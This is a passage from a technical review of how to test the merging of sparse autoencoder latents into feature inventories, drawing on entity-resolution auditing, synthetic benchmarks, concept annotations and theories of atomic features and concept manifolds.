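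All of these scores need correct labels for at least some of the data, and a random sample of pairs will contain almost no matches. In the earlier example of 65,536 latents with about 650 duplicate pairs, only one pair in 3.3 million is a match.

Marchant and Rubinstein's method divides the pairs into bands by similarity score and draws more pairs from the bands where labels most reduce the estimate's uncertainty. It then weights each label by the pair's probability under random drawing divided by its actual probability, so a pair that is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as it would be at random counts a thousandth as much. In their tests, which included data with about 3,000 non-matches for every match, the method needed up to 83% fewer labels for the same accuracy. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) later extended the approach to other performance measures.

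Weighting can't make up for a lack of matches in the sample from the largest band. Suppose judges review 10,000 pairs of latents with dissimilar directions and find no match. As a rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 600,000 missed matches among two billion pairs. Sampling only from the pairs that blocking kept avoids this problem, but the resulting recall ignores every match that blocking dropped.

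Another option is to sample whole entities, find all the records of each, and calculate precision within the sample. This can badly overestimate precision. In an experiment reported in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022), the true precision was 52%, but the estimates were usually close to 100% and always above 80%.

Measuring precision on a sample of entities can overstate it, because false links rarely enter the sample. Suppose a system has made 2,000 links, half of them false, and a researcher samples 1% of the entities. A true link lies inside one entity, so about 10 of the 1,000 true links enter the sample. A false link joins two entities and enters only if the sample includes both, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. The sample therefore contains 0.1 false links on average, and precision appears to be 99%. The researcher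 can correct this estimate using the total number of links, which is already known. Scaling the 10 true links up to 1,000 and dividing by 2,000 gives the correct 50%.

Binette and colleagues applied corrected estimates to PatentsView, a database that groups US patents by inventor. Two staff members independently checked the same 100 inventors. For each one, they started from the system's group, removed wrong patents and searched for missing ones under similar names. An auditor of latents could likewise start from one latent's group, remove misfits, and search labels, decoder directions and firing patterns for missing members. Because the staff accepted the system's grouping wherever they found no error, the estimates may be biased slightly in the system's favour.

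Checking whole groups also yields more information than checking pairs. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a database of 1,000,010 records, 10 of which belong to one entity. Finding all 10 gives a reviewer 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones. The paper also recommends tracking statistics that need no labels, such as the average group size and the proportion of groups that share a name with another group. In an inventory, a sudden rise in average group size after a threshold change could reveal a chain of false merges.

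### Planted features

Artificial data provides an answer key because researchers choose the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations built from known features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. Its main version has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees. In each tree, a feature can fire only if its parent does, and features with the same parent never fire together.

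One of the benchmark's scores matches each latent to the feature whose firing it follows most closely. This matching could serve as an answer key for merging, since two latents matched to the same feature belong together. But the recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, which leaves little room for duplicates, so a test of merging would need a much wider SAE.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark gives every feature a random direction. A parent and its child, or two children of one parent, are therefore no more alike in direction than unrelated features. In the word data of Prieto and colleagues, by contrast, "December" and "Christmas" had similar directions. A rule that merges latents by decoder cosine would rarely confuse related features in the benchmark, so its precision there would probably be higher than on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as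 a minimum test, since a design that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model.

As in Plascencia's experiment, SAEs can reconstruct artificial data well without recovering its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on data with 3,200 features of widely varying frequency. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. An answer key should therefore leave out latents whose best match is poor.

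The fourth design, Top-K, recovered 43% of these features, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. But on real activations, Top-K SAEs with frozen random parts did about as well as fully trained ones. According to the study, Top-K's advantage came from the simplified data, so the best merging method on planted features may not be the best on real ones.

### Human concept annotations

In some domains, people have already labelled which examples contain which concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds with labelled attributes, such as a striped belly, and of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models and compared two ways of matching latents to concepts.

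One-to-one matching picks the single latent whose firing has the highest F1 score for the concept. Many-to-one matching builds a small group:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the images with the concept.
2. Set aside the images it covers, and pick the latent that best matches the rest.
3. Treat the group as active when any member fires, and stop when another latent no longer raises the group's F1 score.

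Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. Latent A fires on 60 of them and on nothing else. Latent B fires on 30 of the other 40 and on 10 unrelated images. Latent C is nearly a copy of A and fires on 55 of the same 60. One-to-one matching picks A, with an F1 of 0.75. Taking the two best latents by individual score would add C, which covers no new image. The many-to-one method adds B instead, which raises the F1 to 0.90.

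In the experiments, groups of up to three latents consistently beat single latents. This supports the idea that a concept can be spread over several latents, but it doesn't test for duplicates, because the method skips copies such as C. A researcher could check an existing merged group by calculating F1 scores for the whole group and for each member. Adding a copy would leave the group's score unchanged, adding a sibling would raise it, and adding an unrelated latent would lower it.

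A matching score also needs a baseline, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match by accident. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also compared trained and untrained SAEs on three existing measures of SAE quality. One measure hardly distinguished them on either set of images, another failed only on the bird images, and the third scored the untrained SAEs higher.

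Klotz and colleagues checked that the matches weren't accidents of correlation by using an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If a solid belly becomes striped, the "striped" group should switch on and the "solid" group should switch off. The score is the average change in the groups that should switch on minus the average change in the groups that should switch off, so a perfect result is 1 − (−1) = 2. A group that is too broad will often fire on both pictures, which counts as no change.

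This test sometimes contradicted the matching scores. For Top-K SAEs on the bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated for groups and negatively correlated for single latents. Matching alone is therefore not enough to check an inventory. Annotations also limit what a researcher can check, because a merge of two kinds of stripe will look correct if the annotators marked only "striped".

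### Tests of function

A researcher can also replace a group's latents with the merged version and measure what changes. The simplest measure is reconstruction quality on new text. The researcher can then feed the reconstruction back into the language model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

A merge could leave the language model's average loss almost unchanged while shifting many individual predictions. It is therefore worth reporting both the share of the model's performance that the reconstruction preserves and the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move. The shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues tested preserved 0.957 of the performance, close to the 0.963 for separate SAEs, on a scale where replacing every activation with the average counts as 0. Its KL divergence was about 20% higher, at 0.330 compared with 0.274.

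Steering tests can check whether a merged group still has the right effect. One common test edits a fact, for example by making a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The researcher would make the same edit with the original latents and with the merged one, then compare the results.

Small differences in the results of these tests are often due to chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran standard tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then used the spread to calculate how far apart two single results must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

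| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a concept from one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Recognizing a concept from one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading cue, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one category but not others, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

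In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The last two tests also have a more basic fault, because with 500 latents switched off, their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use either test. For a merged inventory, concept recognition on many datasets is a safer choice. Using the same seed before and after merging should also cancel some of the noise.

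Functional tests are better at exposing harmful merges than at confirming correct ones, because a group can pass without representing one feature. SAEs with partly random weights did about as well as trained ones at editing facts, and the merge of "French text" with "legal language" would pass any test limited to French contracts.

### Whether a group can be described

Researchers can score a merged group's label the same way they score a single latent's. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scores a latent's label by the share of excerpts for which a judge correctly predicts whether the latent fires.

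A bad merge can still score well if one member of the group fires much more often than the others. Suppose one latent in a group fires 900 times and another 100 times, and the label describes only the first. Half of the test excerpts activate the group. If those excerpts are drawn in proportion to how often each latent fires, a judge using the label can get 95% of the test right. If they are drawn equally from the two latents, the judge gets only 75% right. The test should therefore draw equally from each member.

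High label scores also do not show that a latent reflects anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. Scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

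Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random networks scored well because they still represented each word consistently. For example, a latent that fires only on "dog" is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained network from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. It is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network, as latents became less tied to single words, but stayed low in random networks. Merging raises entropy automatically, though, since a group of latents for eight unrelated words also has 3 bits. High entropy in a merged group therefore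 means little unless random groups of the same size score lower.

Two studies from 2026 add to these doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Even when each latent's encoder direction was random, about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in automatic labelling scores to choices in the labelling pipeline. A comparison of label scores before and after merging should therefore use the same labelling model, judge, prompts and method of choosing examples.

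It should also report how many groups receive a usable label. Ognev and colleagues found that labels for their shared latents scored about as well as those for separate SAEs, but they compared only labels that had passed a strict clarity test.

### A proposed test protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that combines these practices, not an established standard.

1. Hold out text. Form the groups, set the thresholds and write the labels on one body of text, then run every test on another. The second should include documents in which members of a group could fire separately.
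2. Audit merges and non-merges. Draw pairs from several bands of similarity, including pairs that the inventory keeps apart. Statistics Canada, as Binette, Baek and colleagues describe, samples record pairs by strength of evidence and may give the same pair to two or more reviewers. Vashishth and colleagues also kept their judges from knowing which method had produced a group. For latents, the judges should use the four categories suggested earlier, from copies to unrelated latents.
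3. Check whole groups as well. Draw latents at random and review the group around each one. B-cubed precision is an average over latents, so the average in this sample estimates it directly.
4. Compare with random merges. Build random groups of the same sizes from latents that fire about as often, and run the same tests of function and labelling on them. Repeat the procedure on an SAE with frozen random directions.
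5. Report uncertainty. Repeat the noisy tests with several seeds, and give a range for each score. Pairs from one group are not independent, so the calculation should resample whole groups.

Any rule that merges features with similar directions will beat random merging on reconstruction, because merging usually loses more energy when the directions are further apart. Pairs that fall just below the rule's threshold are a harder baseline. If merging them does no more damage than merging the accepted pairs, the tests don't support the threshold.

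The audit will usually measure precision much better than recall. Suppose an inventory merges 2,000 pairs and rejects 40,000 others that were similar enough to consider, and judges review 200 of each. They approve 170 of the merges, so precision is 0.85, with a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.90. They find four rejected pairs that belong together, which implies 800 missed matches across all 40,000, with an interval of about 300 to 2,000. With about 1,700 correct merges, recall could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.85, and missed matches among pairs too dissimilar to be considered could lower it further.

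Binette and Steorts warn that ignoring such uncertainty leads to overconfidence in any later analysis. If an auditor uses this inventory to count a model's medical features, the count should come with a range that allows for wrong merges and missed ones.

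## Where does the comparison with records and relations fail?

Entity resolution assumes that facts outside the database settle every question of identity. Customer records describe people, and how many people there are and who they are doesn't depend on the database. Katherine Doyle is still one person if a shop loses half its records or installs new software. A clerk who can't tell whether two records are hers can phone her and ask.

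Merging two records is correct if they refer to the same entity, but nobody knows whether latents have anything equivalent to refer to. The width, sparsity and seed of an SAE all affect which latents it learns. Latents from different dictionaries can still refer to the same thing if the language model contains a definite set of features, which the dictionaries recover more or less well. If it doesn't, a merge can be useful for some purpose, but no fact could make it correct.

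### Testing for canonical units

Leask and colleagues made this question testable by experiment. They require a canonical set of units to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken down further. A correct list of the shop's customers has all three properties, because there is only one such list, it includes every customer, and no customer is made up of other customers.

SAE stitching, which also gave indirect evidence about merging, tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one or swapping them. Latents of the larger dictionary with no close match in the smaller one are "novel latents", which should add missing information. The rest are "reconstruction latents", which have to replace existing latents in the smaller dictionary.

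*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask on the same work, compares two GPT-2 dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 had no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 among the 768 in the smaller one, and adding all 657 cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 on other text. The smaller dictionary therefore seems to lack the feature rather than represent it coarsely.

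Stitching shows that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but a large enough dictionary could still contain everything. The number of novel latents also depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope. The test also gives only indirect evidence about uniqueness. Dictionaries of different sizes hold some of the same information in different latents, but stitching does not compare two equally good dictionaries of the same size.

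One test of whether latents are atomic used a meta-SAE, a second SAE that breaks the first SAE's decoder directions into parts. It had 2,304 latents for the first SAE's 49,152 directions, and about four were active for each direction. Many of the parts were easy to interpret. The direction of a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", along with less obvious parts such as electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

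Two checks suggest that these parts are not just artifacts of the meta-SAE. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This test was fairly easy because the other four latents were random, and "scientist" and "Germany" rule out most random latents even if they fit many other German scientists. In the second, stronger check, the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary small SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

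The reusable parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Splitting a description into parts also doesn't mean that the thing it describes can be split the same way. A customer record breaks down into a surname, a street and a birth date, but the customer does not. Similarly, a direction with reusable parts could still represent something that the language model processes as a unit. To find out, researchers would have to test whether later layers respond to "Einstein" as a whole or to each part separately.

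Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Concepts that form a curve

When a concept varies continuously, the number of entries for it can be arbitrary even if everyone agrees on what the concept is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. As with the ring of months in Mistral-7B, moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's predictions.

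An SAE can represent such a curve in several ways. In what the study calls capture, a small fixed group of latents represents the whole curve, and their relative strengths give the position. In shattering, each latent fires only on its own stretch. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. SAEs of five designs mostly showed dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they fired once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. An inventory could have entries for "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s", or a single entry for years, and the shape of the curve does not determine which to use.

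SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the same curve at different points, as with the ring of months. Suppose a model represents hue as a circle, with all hues equally common, and each of two SAEs covers it with eight evenly spaced latents. If the second set is rotated by half a step, or 22.5 degrees, the two SAEs have the same loss. Each latent then has two equally good matches in the other set, each with a cosine of 0.92. Connected components at a threshold of 0.9 would put all sixteen latents in one group, while a threshold of 0.95 would give no matches. The two sets divide the circle at different points, so neither result misidentifies which latents are the same.

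Latents that share a curve are also hard to find by their similarity. The study compared five ways of grouping latents, including an Ising model, a method from physics that gives each pair a coupling. The coupling is positive if two latents fire together more often than their separate frequencies and their links to other latents would predict, and negative if less often. Latents that share a curve rarely fire together, so their coupling is strongly negative, whereas for unrelated latents it is near zero.

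On nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures, the Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activations did not separate them. This small test suggests a difference from customer records. Two records of one person usually resemble each other, or both resemble a third record, whereas two latents on one curve can have very different directions and never fire together.

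A curve can also take up latents that the dictionary needs for other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how latents are allocated among features during training. An ordinary on-off feature needs one latent, and a second would not help. But on a circle, SAEs reached a lower loss with 8 latents than with 4, and a lower loss still with 24, by dividing the circle more finely.

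Suppose a circular feature occurs on one token in 100, and one more latent would lower the loss by 0.0001 each time. That latent would lower the average loss by one millionth. A new latent for an on-off feature that occurs on one token in 10 million would lower it by at most one ten-millionth, so training should divide the circle again instead.

In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and n latents reduce a feature's loss in proportion to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents finds grows only as

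N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Correct deduplication would leave 3% of its entries.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their best evidence suggests that real SAEs may not. When the artificial features varied in strength as well as position, which is probably more realistic, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. In Gemma Scope, few latents had the very close neighbours that finely dividing a curve would produce. In the one dictionary where they examined latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, that neighbour was always a dead latent.

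### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest case for a definite set of features. Peng and colleagues assume that a model builds every activation vector as a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, which they call atoms. Earlier uniqueness results, including the one Song and colleagues use, compare dictionaries of the same size. Peng and colleagues proved that if the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of atoms, no dictionary of any size can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

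Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M and only approximate the data. For these, Peng and colleagues proved that a dictionary of m latents recovers the most common atoms, provided it allows the right number of latents to be active. They call this the recovery principle. It covers any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m-th most common. This guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the number of latents only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered, although simulated SAEs recovered many more than the guaranteed number.

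If the theory is right, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different text should share latents, and large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. The first prediction fits the stitching results, since a small dictionary that holds only the most common atoms would be incomplete, and a larger one would add novel latents.

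The tests of these predictions used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. The next table compares this persistence with agreement between two seeds.

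| Gemini latents | Matched in a second seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The last column doesn't compare the rows fairly, because the smallest dictionary had to match eight others and the largest only two. The researchers also matched each larger dictionary separately, so a latent's counterparts in two of them could each have a cosine of 0.7 with the latent and still be at right angles to each other.

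For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in another collection's dictionary. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, gave a median match rate of 1% and a maximum of 15%. A similar overall shape across the collections therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement among SAEs.

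The third prediction contradicts the usual view that latents get narrower as dictionaries get wider. Peng and colleagues compared latents with labelled lists of word beginnings, places and species. At every level from general to specific, the latents in the two largest dictionaries matched the categories best on average. Some general latents broke up and later returned. The table shows the share of words on which the main latent for "starts with a" fired, grouped by the first two letters.

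| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain this with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, cats and dogs. A dictionary with room for one latent learns a mixture of all three. With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on pets in general. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately. Splitting and composition would then be temporary effects of a dictionary that is too small or too sparse. "Einstein" could also be a molecule, though nobody has shown that a larger GPT-2 dictionary with more active latents would separate its parts.

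These results are good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes find some of the same structure, but the theory is hard to refute because its guarantee depends on the number of active latents, and nobody knows the right number. The researchers had allowed more active latents in wider dictionaries, and the loss and return of the general "a" latent disappeared when they allowed 128 in every dictionary. Using 128 in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary also cut its persistence from 73% to 59%. Embedding models may also be a favourable case for the theory. Most of the evidence on duplicates comes from the activations inside language models, where the predictions are still untested.

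Two of the theory's conditions matter especially for canonicalization. The first requires the directions in any small group to be clearly independent. This excludes exact duplicates, so the theory can't explain the redundant latents that Zhang and Wang found. The second requires every atom to occur sometimes without each of the others, with a modified version for general and specific features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. Katherine and her husband are still two people even if they always shop together on one account, but it is much less clear what would make two features distinct if they never occur apart.

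Curves can arise from ordinary features that fire in overlapping patterns, so they don't necessarily contradict the theory. Peng and colleagues reproduced the curved arrangement of dates using only how strongly twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini dictionary fired on the 366 possible dates. But the researchers chose the latents by inspection, and an SAE that divided a continuous curve would also learn twelve latents spread around a ring. Colours would be a better test than months, which have fixed boundaries. If the boundaries between colours fell at the same hues in SAEs trained from two different seeds, that would be evidence for atoms.

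Even a definite set of atoms need not match the concepts that people want to list. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines atoms by how well they reconstruct activations and how reliably one can tell their combinations apart. The paper calls the second property stability, but it concerns a single dictionary and does not measure whether latents recur between runs. An SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive scored at least 98 out of 100 for stability in all eight of the paper's combinations of model and data.

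They then compared its atoms with HowNet, in which experts describe word meanings using a fixed set of basic components. A few atoms matched a single component, but most components were spread over several atoms from different layers. An inventory with one entry per atom would therefore differ from one with one entry per HowNet component.

### Other ways in which latents differ from records

More text can strengthen or weaken the shop's evidence about the Doyle records, but it can't change whether they belong to one woman. Whether two latents match, however, can depend on the text used to compare them, as it did for the two "bank" latents in business news and a river guide. In the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found a latent that fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary has a separate latent for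 each, and which of them the broad latent matches would depend on the text. A larger sample would make the comparison more precise but wouldn't show which mixture of text is right, so anyone claiming that two latents are the same has to specify the text on which they agree.

Sameness between latents also comes in degrees. K. Doyle-Marsh either is or is not Katherine Doyle, and a match probability of 0.975 is the shop's confidence that they are the same person. An activation similarity of 0.975 can be an exact measurement of two latents that differ slightly. Researchers who treat it as a probability assume that the two latents either are or are not the same.

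Latents carry magnitudes as well, and two dictionaries can agree on when a feature occurs but not on how strongly. Suppose the pet and cat atoms are at right angles and both have a strength of 1 in a text about cats. One dictionary writes this text as pet + cat. Another has a latent for pet and one along the direction "cat minus half of pet", and writes the same text as

1.5 × pet + (cat − 0.5 × pet)

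Both dictionaries produce the same sum, and their pet latents fire on the same texts, but on cats one pet latent fires at 1 and the other at 1.5. Training a Top-K SAE does not favor either version, because it limits how many latents are active and not how strongly they fire. For hierarchies like this one, Peng and colleagues prove only that a dictionary recovers when each feature is active, because the directions are not unique. A customer's record has no comparable quantity that could vary while her identity stayed the same.

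Unlike merging two customer records, which leaves the customers themselves unchanged, merging latents changes the dictionary's output unless the inventory only groups them without modifying the SAE. The effect of one change can also depend on the others. Bussmann and Leask built a combined SAE by collecting novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes. If they did not retrain the decoder, reconstruction began to worsen once they had added latents from too many dictionaries. The latents still overlapped, with cosines of up to 0.7. Together they added too much along the directions they shared, which checking each addition separately would not have revealed.

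The right level of detail depends on the task. Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday latent in their smallest GPT-2 dictionary splits into latents for individual days in a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the day latents' directions. A filter that finds appointments in text needs only the weekday latent. Someone studying how a model computes which day comes three days after Tuesday needs the latents for all seven days, and probably their arrangement around a circle. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

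### Problems that relations and records share

Some of these difficulties also arise with records and relations. A shop must choose the level of detail in its customer files, since it may want one entry per household for catalogues and one per person for birthday offers, but both lists refer to the same people. Relation phrases have no such shared set of underlying things, so people must choose how much a group such as "spouse of" should cover. When one phrase entails another but not the reverse, a hierarchy often suits them better than separate groups.

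Whether two phrases are synonyms also depends on context, so some researchers attach types to the arguments or group individual uses of a phrase. A researcher could similarly match the broad "transform" latent separately in engineering text and in film reviews.

Identity can be disputed even for things that have names and addresses. Suppose one database lists a bakery under its old owner, and another lists it under a new owner, with a new name and new premises but the same staff and recipes. Linking the two entries may be right for a food guide, which counts one bakery, but wrong for a tax office, which counts two businesses. Company registers avoid many such disputes by issuing numbers, which settle the question by convention. The identity of people is unusually easy to settle, so comparing latents only with people exaggerates how different latents are.

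A group can be useful without corresponding to an independent entity. Formal concept analysis is a mathematical method for grouping the objects in a table by their attributes. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, and it must include every object that has those attributes. The table determines the concepts exactly, and adding information to it can create new ones. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pizzas, one with tomato and aubergine and the other with shallot and mushroom. They share no listed attribute and no ingredient. When the analysis includes information about the ingredients, both belong to a concept of pizzas with only vegan ingredients.

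An inventory of latents could be relative in the same way, with groups that are exact for a stated dictionary, body of text and set of measurements. That would deal with context and level of detail, but not with magnitudes or the effect of merging on reconstruction, which have no counterpart in the older fields. A phrase does not express a relation at a numerical strength such as 1.5, and grouping two phrases does not change the articles they came from.
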